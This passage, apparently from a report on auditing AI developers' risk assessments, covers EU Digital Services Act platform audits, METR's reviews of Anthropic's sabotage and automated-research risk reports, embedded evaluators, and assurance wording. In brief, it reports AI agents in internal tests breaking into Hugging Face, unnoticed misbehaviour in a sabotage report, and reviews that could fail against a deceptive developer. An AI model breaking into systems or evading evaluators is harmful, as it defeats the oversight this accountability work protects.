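FTI was quite demanding about X's reasoning but less so about whether X had found its risks. Its conclusion on Article 34(1) was positive with comments, and its only complaint was that X had finished its assessment late. FTI based this conclusion on the assessment, documents and interviews with staff. It did not describe any test for omissions, such as making its own list of risks or searching for ones X had missed.

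FTI also gave little detail about its criteria. In the space where auditors must describe them, it repeatedly listed the kinds of information it had collected, such as interviews and internal documents. A second auditor checking whether X deserved to fail would have had to infer the standard from FTI's explanations.

### X changes its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for its second audit. The table compares the two firms' conclusions.

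| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider how design and policies affect them (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep supporting documents (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion | Positive, possibly with comments |
| Mitigate the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |

BDO declined to give a conclusion on ten duties in total, all under investigation. It said it hadn't seen enough of the reasoning behind the Commission's case to identify every risk or design suitable tests. The 2025 audit therefore doesn't show whether X ever explained the halved rating for illegal sales. When people began misusing Grok's image tool that December, the latest audit contained no conclusion on X's risk assessment.

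Albert sees a danger that platforms will replace inconvenient auditors with more deferential ones. X could have predicted that BDO would hold back, because BDO belongs to the industry body that had advised auditors to do so. But that doesn't prove X switched for this reason. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it from time to time, because an auditor who stays too long may become too close to the client.

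Seventeen of the 19 companies kept their first auditor. The other company that switched, AliExpress, began with KPMG and by 2026 was using FTI, the firm that had been very critical of X. One suspicious switch doesn't show a general pattern, but it does show that a company can replace a critical audit with one that reaches no conclusion on the same duties. AI developers that hire their own auditors could do the same. A simple precaution would be to require the new auditor to report what happened to each of the old auditor's findings.

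### The second year's figures

The accounting firm KPMG compared audits of 23 services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Across all duties, positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. The rest were positive with comments.

Audits of systemic risk duties were harder to pass. The table shows the second-year conclusions on three duties. Some totals differ from 100 percent because of rounding.

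| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design and policies affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The figures for all duties exclude cases with no conclusion. On the same basis, about 39 percent of conclusions on identifying and assessing risks were positive, half the rate for all duties. Auditors had much less trouble with the duty to keep documents, where 87 percent of conclusions were positive. They can check for a missing file more easily than they can show that somebody rated a risk badly.

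Leaving out those cases can also make a set of audits look better when nothing has improved. Suppose auditors give 100 conclusions in the first year: 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. The next year the platforms behave as before, but auditors decline to give a conclusion on five of the 11 duties the platforms had failed. With only 95 conclusions left, the positive share rises to 76 percent and the negative share falls to 6 percent.

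X's two negative conclusions on systemic risk disappeared from the count in this way. It is unclear how much of the overall improvement has the same cause. Some of it may be real, and some may come from changes in which services were audited, since four of the 23 were having their first audit.

The overall opinions are even less informative, because a single failed duty makes them negative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. A service with 50 duties and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one has about a 95 percent chance of failing at least one. An AI audit with the same rule would fail nearly every developer, so its readers would need to see the conclusion on each duty.

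Auditors didn't apply the label consistently. X hadn't failed any duty, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because so many duties were under investigation. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Someone who compared only the labels might conclude that X had done worse.

Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first year but had the largest share of them in the second, apparently with the same auditor. Its compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have become stricter. KPMG also had to apply Wikipedia's result for each article of the law to every duty in that article, which could exaggerate the change.

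KPMG thinks platforms' systems for assessing risk matured in the second year, though it still sees gaps in their documentation. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has a stake in the question. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, compared what platforms wrote about elections and public debate in the first two rounds and found no substantive progress.

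Both assessments could be right, because a platform can add policies, training and approval forms while describing the same risks to elections in much the same way.

### When a regulator checks the ratings

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products properly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal items.

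To check this, an independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The Commission also used customs data and information from outsiders, and found that Temu hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

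This evidence was more about Temu's likelihood rating than its paperwork. The Commission could show that the rating was too low without deciding whether an unsafe toy was worse than a stolen password. An auditor could similarly test an AI model by asking it a sample of realistic medical questions and having doctors mark the answers. If the developer had rated dangerous advice as rare but a tenth of the answers were dangerous, that would be strong evidence that the rating was too low.

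But the Commission had an advantage that AI auditors often lack, because chargers and toys already have safety standards that a laboratory can test them against. Doctors may agree that telling someone to ignore chest pain is dangerous, but no test can establish whether a chatbot has made its users slightly more cynical about the news.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement reported by Jahangir (2026) in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, it pointed out that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and said it had since improved its systems. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, sees a wider difficulty for platforms because the law defines their risk assessment duties vaguely.

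That complaint is fair in borderline cases, but it's a weaker defence for a company that relied on industry-wide information when it could have tested its own products. Article 34 requires an assessment specific to the service, so Temu had some warning of what the Commission would look for.

An audit might have caught the problem earlier, but Temu hadn't published one by December 2025. The Commission's decision came two years after it placed Temu under the stricter rules. AI developers release several models in that time, so a regulator that took as long would often be judging a product that no longer existed.

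Britain also relies on its regulator. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, decides whether they have done so. Services don't need an independent audit every year. "Suitable and sufficient" is about as vague as "diligently", but Ofcom publishes risk profiles that services must take into account and guidance on when to rate a risk high, medium or low. Ofcom also doesn't have to worry, as a private auditor might, that the regulator will later contradict its judgement.

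### The reports of late 2026

The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026, and auditors again left some areas unassessed because of open investigations. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that KPMG had declined to assess TikTok's measures to protect children because of an open investigation. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein. After three years of audits, it is still unsettled whether a regulator's investigation should stop an auditor from giving an opinion.

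Some auditors challenged their clients. AliExpress rated fraud on its platform as "very low", but its auditor, FTI, found that the company hadn't shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough. The two assessments don't directly contradict each other, because FTI was discussing safeguards and not all fraud involves such products, but AliExpress's confidence still needs explaining. The European Commission fined the company €550 million in July 2026.

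FTI also failed Pornhub on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, which shows that an auditor can reach a firm conclusion about a disputed trade-off.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on child protection may have made this easier, since they gave platforms and auditors something to measure against. KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that duty. But FTI had already failed X on protecting children in 2024, so the choice of auditor may matter as much as the guidance.

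One year's ratings are also becoming harder to compare with the next year's. Meta changed how it ranks systemic risks and merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram, cutting the total length by 45 percent. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein also changed how they score risks, according to Scott and Jahangir. If a risk falls from "high" to "medium" in the same year that the scale changes, readers can't tell whether the service became safer.

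A company may have a good reason to change its scale, particularly if the old one was crude. An auditor could ask it to score the same risks on both scales for one year. If a risk is "high" on the old scale and "medium" on the new one, with no change in the evidence, the difference comes from the new scale. AI developers revise their frameworks often, so their auditors should probably ask for this routinely.

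The platforms are at least adding AI harms to their lists. Google's new entries include discussing suicide with AI and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere. An auditor could question that choice, because Grok had produced such images less than a year earlier.

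### ChatGPT comes under the same rules

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which makes an AI developer's assessment of harm subject to these audit rules. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers users' questions partly by searching the web.

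The law will require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, fundamental rights, children, and physical and mental well-being, among other things, and to consider both severity and probability. OpenAI's own governance framework includes no estimate of either for harmful manipulation, so the company will have to assess some harms that it has not yet rated itself.

The duty to assess important new features before launch could also apply to an update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users. If such an update counted as a new feature with a critical impact on mental well-being, OpenAI would have to assess the risk before releasing it. An auditor would have to decide whether OpenAI had correctly recognised that an assessment was needed.

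MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of November, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December. The Commission allows four months from notification and gives the date as "by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is the end of December, so November is almost certainly a mistake.

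The first audit will take much longer. The period it covers starts four months after notification, and the auditor has up to a year from then to complete the report. OpenAI's first audit is therefore due around the end of 2027. Companies have up to three months after receiving the report to publish it, so the public might not see it until spring 2028. Platforms have usually published their risk assessments at the same time as their audits, so OpenAI's risk assessment may not be public until then either.

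It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The declared figure of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU counts people who use its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission disagreed, OpenAI might have to list misleading news summaries as a risk, but not emotional dependence that develops in conversations without a web search.

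OpenAI's auditor will have more material to use than the first platform auditors did. Three rounds of reports are available for comparison, and Google has already listed unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk. Outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and auditors may use their published research. But OpenAI will choose its auditor, and if the Commission opens an investigation into OpenAI's risk assessment before the end of 2027, the auditor may decline to judge that assessment.

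Some of the most serious harms may fall outside the audit. The law covers risks from services used in the EU, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal tests. An auditor could give ChatGPT's risk assessment a positive conclusion without asking how OpenAI had rated the danger of those tests.

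## Reviews of AI developers so far, and the access they had

OpenAI's first audit under the Digital Services Act is about a year away. For now, outsiders know how AI developers identify harms mostly from researchers who scored the companies' published policies, and from a few reviewers to whom the companies gave internal access.

### Scoring what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. In its July 2025 ratings, the institute scored how far five developers' frameworks committed them to identifying risks.

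| | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 30% | 30% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| *of which: justified exclusions* | *half of the above* | *10%* | *10%* | *10%* | *0%* | *0%* |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 41% | 36% | 25% | 69% | 1% |
| Risk identification overall | | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |

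A company earns half of its score for known risks by covering the risks in published research and taxonomies, and the other half by justifying and documenting any omissions. For unknown risks, it earns points by committing to open-ended red teaming with enough time, expertise and access to the model. Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a danger could lead to harm.

The scores for exclusions matter most for a harm register, and none is above 10 percent. If a framework doesn't mention discrimination, a reader usually can't tell whether the company considered including it and decided not to, or never thought of it.

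Meta came first overall despite scoring zero for both exclusions and unknown risks, because risk modelling carries so much weight. Without risk modelling, Meta would have tied with xAI for last place and OpenAI would have come first. Good models of known dangers are useful, but a company that has them can still overlook other dangers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The median for risk identification was 16 percent, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

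The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best competitor on every criterion. It was 54 percent overall and 47 percent for risk identification. An auditor without a severity benchmark could use the same idea, because a developer can't easily call a practice impossible when a rival has committed to it. But if all 12 companies overlook the same thing, the comparison won't reveal it.

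SaferAI's criteria come from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, and some of the same people worked on both. Anthropic's score of 34 percent means that its commitments match about a third of SaferAI's ideal, not that it finds a third of its harms. SaferAI published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers who prefer a different ideal can see where they disagree.

The larger problem is that both sets of scores measure promises. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not their quality. Anthropic scored zero for unknown risks in July 2025, but a year later it searched its old test runs and found the break-ins nobody had noticed, while another company could promise such a search and never carry it out.

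California law may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that promises 200 hours of red teaming for every model could clearly break that promise, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" probably couldn't. Low scores put some pressure on companies to be specific, but they may prefer a low score to a fine.

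### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that particular dangers from its models are low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that two Claude models, acting on their own, would contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low, though it doubted parts of the argument. It also admitted that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

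METR (2026) reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and noted misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it. An auditor of the process should assess the argument even when the conclusion is right, because a developer may reuse a weak argument and reach the wrong conclusion next time.

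METR's most detailed review came that autumn, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving Anthropic less time to find and fix problems. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, training figures and staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

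In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

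Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was literally true. But someone who read only that statement might have imagined a factor of 1.3, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic was unsure. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

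METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

METR's own numbers are uncertain too. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that its team wasn't unanimous. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks were. That range is too wide for METR to show that "less than two" was wrong. METR has a stronger case that Anthropic should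 have told the public about the uncertainty it described in private.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the danger worse.

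That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but it doesn't rule out a second opinion. Anthropic could give another team the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and let that team report whether it agreed with METR. This would take more of Anthropic's researchers' time, but readers would no longer have to rely on a single group's judgement.

### One rating, not a whole register

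METR judged results by asking whether a rating was right and whether the evidence supported it, which is an important part of outcome-based assurance. It also found differences between what Anthropic wrote internally and what it told everyone else. Checking whether Anthropic had published its report on time would not have revealed them.

But Anthropic decided which dangers its risk report would cover, and METR's November review concerned only one section. That review can't show whether Anthropic left out another danger or properly ranked the danger in that section against the rest. If Larkfield, the invented developer, had published a risk report on hidden instructions to its coding agent, a reviewer could have approved every sentence without learning that users were becoming dependent on its chatbot.

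The Opus 4.6 review came closer to an omission test, because METR noticed something that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In a full omission test, the reviewer would also investigate why the assessment missed it.

METR sets out the dimensions on which it judges a report, but they aren't an agreed standard, so another reviewer could choose different ones and reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. In its May review, for example, METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. A reviewer acting for investors or hospitals might have considered that the main question.

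In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk about auditing for the danger of people losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about this danger that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If the evidence stays private, outsiders have to trust the reviewers' judgement, and researchers can't use the evidence to develop good standards.

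The objection is strongest for final conclusions, such as "the risk is very low", and matters less for narrower findings. An auditor can establish that a developer's public and private estimates differ, or that a harm is missing despite 140 messages about it, before anyone settles how to measure loss of control. Publishing more evidence would help with both kinds of finding, and developers could probably release much of it once it had lost its commercial value.

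### Plans to make reviews routine

Anthropic invited METR's reviews. Brundage and colleagues want a more regular arrangement, and propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. By METR's own account of its methods in 2025, its reviews were far below the highest level.

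Labels like these would have been useful in 2026. METR published a review of another section of the same August risk report two weeks before its November review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight, but a reader could easily have given it the same weight as the November one.

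Developers could also employ internal auditors, as Gomez and colleagues suggest. Because internal auditors are there all year, they could write an expected-harm list for each new product and follow up on anything missing from the register. But the public would seldom see their findings. Few developers seem to have committed to internal auditing, since seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for it.

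In 2026, California lawmakers considered another approach, in which the state approves private verification organisations and developers choose among them. This gives the state some control over who may do the work without requiring it to hire hundreds of AI specialists. But someone still has to decide what an approved organisation should look for in a harm register.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI has promised something similar.

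Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work there. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

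- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first tier, so reviewer access is narrowest on one of the dangers that developers treat as most severe. A leak about biological weapons could be dangerous, so some caution is reasonable, but that risk is a better reason to limit the publication of details than to allow a veto over the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

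### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its research and engineering. This free use has financial value, and a group that studies the newest models would find it hard to work without them.

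Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

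A developer that pays its evaluator is doing what companies do with financial auditors, and few donors could fund permanent teams inside every large developer. Still, an evaluator paid by a single client may hesitate to publish findings that could end the contract. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so bad news about AI models could lose it other clients too. If every developer paid into a common fund and someone else distributed the money, no developer could punish an evaluator by withholding payment.

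Who chooses the evaluator may matter as much as the fee. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. But Anthropic chose METR itself. It could reply that few organisations have the expertise, and that waiting for a regulator would have meant having no evaluators inside the company in 2026. Anthropic already has one alternative. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

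If developers choose from several approved auditors, competition could make audits better or worse. Auditors might invent better tests, specialise in areas such as child safety, and finish before the next model comes out. They might also win business by asking easier questions. A buyer can compare prices and deadlines, but can't easily tell whether a favourable report is due to a good developer or a careless auditor.

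The platform audits offer some evidence for both views, since most platforms kept their first auditor but X replaced a critical one with a more cautious one. If a public body assigned auditors to developers, it would keep the variety of approaches and remove the reward for being lenient. It could also repeat a few audits each year to see which auditors were missing things.

Publication has been the most openly contested issue. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

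The terms have varied a lot within a single year. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Four developers had no right of approval over the joint assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although METR says this pilot wasn't designed for robust accountability. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only within narrow categories fixed beforehand.

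A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism in advance. Limiting the company to narrow categories of redaction is much better, but those limits need testing. McCandlish describes the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so its heavy redactions are weak evidence of how Anthropic will apply the new terms. If the embedded evaluators' first report is also missing most of its best evidence, the categories are not as narrow as they seemed.

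### Whether companies act on the findings

Anthropic has made some changes after METR's criticism. Anthropic said the 2025 pilot led it to revise its descriptions of how sabotage could happen and to change some of its practices. During the Opus 4.6 review, it sent METR a revised sabotage report. After the criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote an updated review of the changes it expected Anthropic to publish.

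Rewriting a report is much easier than changing a rating or delaying a model, so these examples are only modest evidence that outside findings affect decisions. The early-warning threshold is a better test. Five days after METR published its November review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based that conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR's review may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic was already planning to publish its own analysis.

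Other evidence is less encouraging. METR recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic track incidents, but Anthropic didn't discover the January 2026 break-in until August. It may have improved its tracking in the meantime, but not enough to catch the break-in sooner. SaferAI's researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments in their frameworks without clear justification.

All of this would be easier to judge if reviewers published their recommendations and reported on each one a year later. Developers should be free to reject a recommendation, since reviewers make mistakes, but should give a reason that the next reviewer can check.

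### Tests that each level of access rules out

The access a developer grants determines which parts of its harm register an auditor can test.

| What the auditor can see | Example | Tests still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Comparing drafts, checking reasons against the company's files, and finding out why a harm is missing |
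| The full internal risk report | Jurkovic and colleagues | Checking the report against complaints, test logs and budgets |
| Selected data and interviews | METR's November assessment | Searching the files for evidence that the developer didn't supply |
| Employee-like access | The METR team that joined Anthropic in October | Reading customers' conversations, or legal advice about incidents |

With published documents alone, an auditor can compare a register's categories with a taxonomy and, if the developer publishes its ratings, run the dominance test. Back-testing is possible only for harms that reach the news. With the full internal report, the auditor can also check whether the developer's public account matches its internal one, but can't learn about complaints that the people who wrote the report never heard about.

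An auditor given selected data and interviews can recalculate the developer's estimates and ask why it lowered a rating. This works well for a danger both sides already have in mind, but it works badly for an omission test because the auditor has to know what to ask for. Nobody at Larkfield would have thought to include the marketing team's cancellation messages in a package of evidence about risk.

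Employee-like access removes much of that problem, since the auditor can look around. But excluding customer data, as Anthropic did, could seriously limit an audit of a consumer product. Larkfield's cancellation messages would probably count as customer data, so an embedded auditor might never see the best evidence of emotional dependence. The auditor also couldn't read a sample of conversations to see how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

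Privacy is a good reason not to let outsiders browse people's intimate conversations, but Larkfield could remove names and let the auditor choose a random sample, or ask users for permission. A summary by Larkfield's staff would be a poor substitute for the conversations, because staff who hadn't recognised dependence as a harm might leave it out.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to get ratings from a second panel. METR's team works under binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. If a similar team at Larkfield wanted crisis counsellors to rate the danger of emotional dependence, it would need Larkfield's permission to show them the evidence. Both panels need to rate the same evidence, so a general description wouldn't be enough.

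## Writing a conclusion the evidence supports

Most people who rely on an audit read its conclusion but never see the files, interviews and test results behind it. A badly worded conclusion can therefore mislead them even if the auditor's work was careful. Accountants have standard forms for these conclusions, which an auditor can adapt to a harm register.

### Four forms of conclusion

An auditor gives an *unmodified* conclusion, which accountants also call "clean", after getting enough evidence and finding no material fault that the company left uncorrected. Otherwise the auditor has to modify the conclusion, in a form that depends on whether they found a fault or couldn't get enough evidence, and on how much of the register the problem affects.

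| | Material but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a fault | Qualified: the process met the criteria "except for" the fault | Adverse: the process did not meet the criteria |
| The auditor lacked evidence | Qualified: the process met the criteria "except for the possible effect" of what the auditor couldn't check | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

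In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISSA 5000, a problem is *pervasive* if it extends beyond specific parts of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. Omitting a single harm could therefore be a pervasive problem. If the register for a companion chatbot left out suicide, for example, an auditor could reasonably give an adverse conclusion even if every other entry was excellent.

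IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) gives examples of both pervasive cases. An adverse conclusion may be appropriate when a company couldn't complete the assessment the law required and used other reporting standards instead. A developer that copied a rival's harm register would be in a similar position. A disclaimer may be appropriate when a company can't support its figures for a location that brings in 80 percent of its revenue. A developer that had no records of how it rated the harms from its main product would be the equivalent.

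Auditors can't add up faults in a harm register the way they add up errors in dollars. For such cases, the IAASB advises in its implementation guide that an auditor may conclude that errors on unrelated subjects are material together if they all make the company look better. If a developer rated five harms one level too low, each error might seem minor, but a reader would want to know if all five harms came from a product the developer was about to launch.

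Auditors normally ask the company to correct a fault before they report, and a corrected figure may need no further mention. But adding a missing harm to a harm register doesn't fix the process that missed it. The auditor should therefore report on the register as it stood on a fixed date and describe later corrections separately. Otherwise, a developer could earn a clean conclusion by copying the auditor's findings into its register just before publication.

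### What the auditor can claim

The auditor's claim could be modest or very ambitious. The table sets out three possibilities for Larkfield, the invented developer, in order of strength.

| Claim | What the auditor measures it against | Strongest conclusion available |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield followed its process | Its written procedures | Reasonable assurance |
| The process suits Larkfield's business and produced a register with no unexplained omissions or inconsistent rankings | Published criteria, applied to Larkfield's files and ratings | Limited assurance on suitability and omissions, reasonable assurance on consistency |
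| The ranking is correct | An agreed severity scale, which most AI harms lack | None |

An auditor can use dated minutes, drafts and interviews to support the claim that Larkfield followed its process, but a hospital or an insurer learns little from that claim about whether the process was any good.

The claim about suitability and omissions is harder to prove. One unexplained omission disproves it, but no search can show that nothing is missing, because neither the auditor nor Larkfield knows every possible harm. Auditors also have little experience of judging whether a process suits an AI developer's business. The negative form of limited assurance fits this claim well. The auditor reports that a meaningful search found nothing to contradict the claim, and describes the search so that readers can judge it.

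An auditor could give reasonable assurance on a narrower claim, such as that the register accounts for every harm in Larkfield's complaints and test results, because the number of files to check is limited. It is even easier to establish that the order is consistent with the ratings, and the auditor can state this positively, because the dominance test covers every pair of harms in the register.

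An auditor could not support the claim that the ranking is correct, however much work they did. ICAEW says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, and "an order that a sensible expert would accept" is one such description. The auditor could learn more about what people think from another hundred interviews, but would still have no standard for choosing between those views.

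Limited assurance would not help either, because it needs equally suitable criteria. An auditor could truthfully write that they found nothing to suggest the ranking was wrong, but they could not have recognised many wrong rankings. The dominance test, for example, left eight possible orders for only four harms.

An auditor can sometimes check part of a ranking against a benchmark. For example, if Larkfield ranks two kinds of data loss by expected cost and has good records of both, an auditor could check whether those two are in the right order. A conclusion about them shouldn't imply anything about the rest of the ranking.

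An auditor giving limited assurance must also investigate anything that suggests a material fault until they can confirm it or rule it out. The IAASB says practitioners sometimes call this a "deep dive". A company that agreed to reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance just because the evidence proved hard to get.

### Uncertainty and missing evidence

ISSA 5000 has two ways for an auditor to tell readers about uncertainty without modifying the conclusion. The first is a section on *inherent limitations*, meaning difficulties in measuring the subject itself. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the auditor warns that a company had to estimate emissions by its suppliers and customers, and that different acceptable methods can make companies hard to compare. Larkfield's auditor might write:

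> Larkfield has estimated the likelihood of harms that have never occurred. A different reasonable method could produce a materially different estimate.

The auditor should include a significant limitation even if the company hasn't mentioned it.

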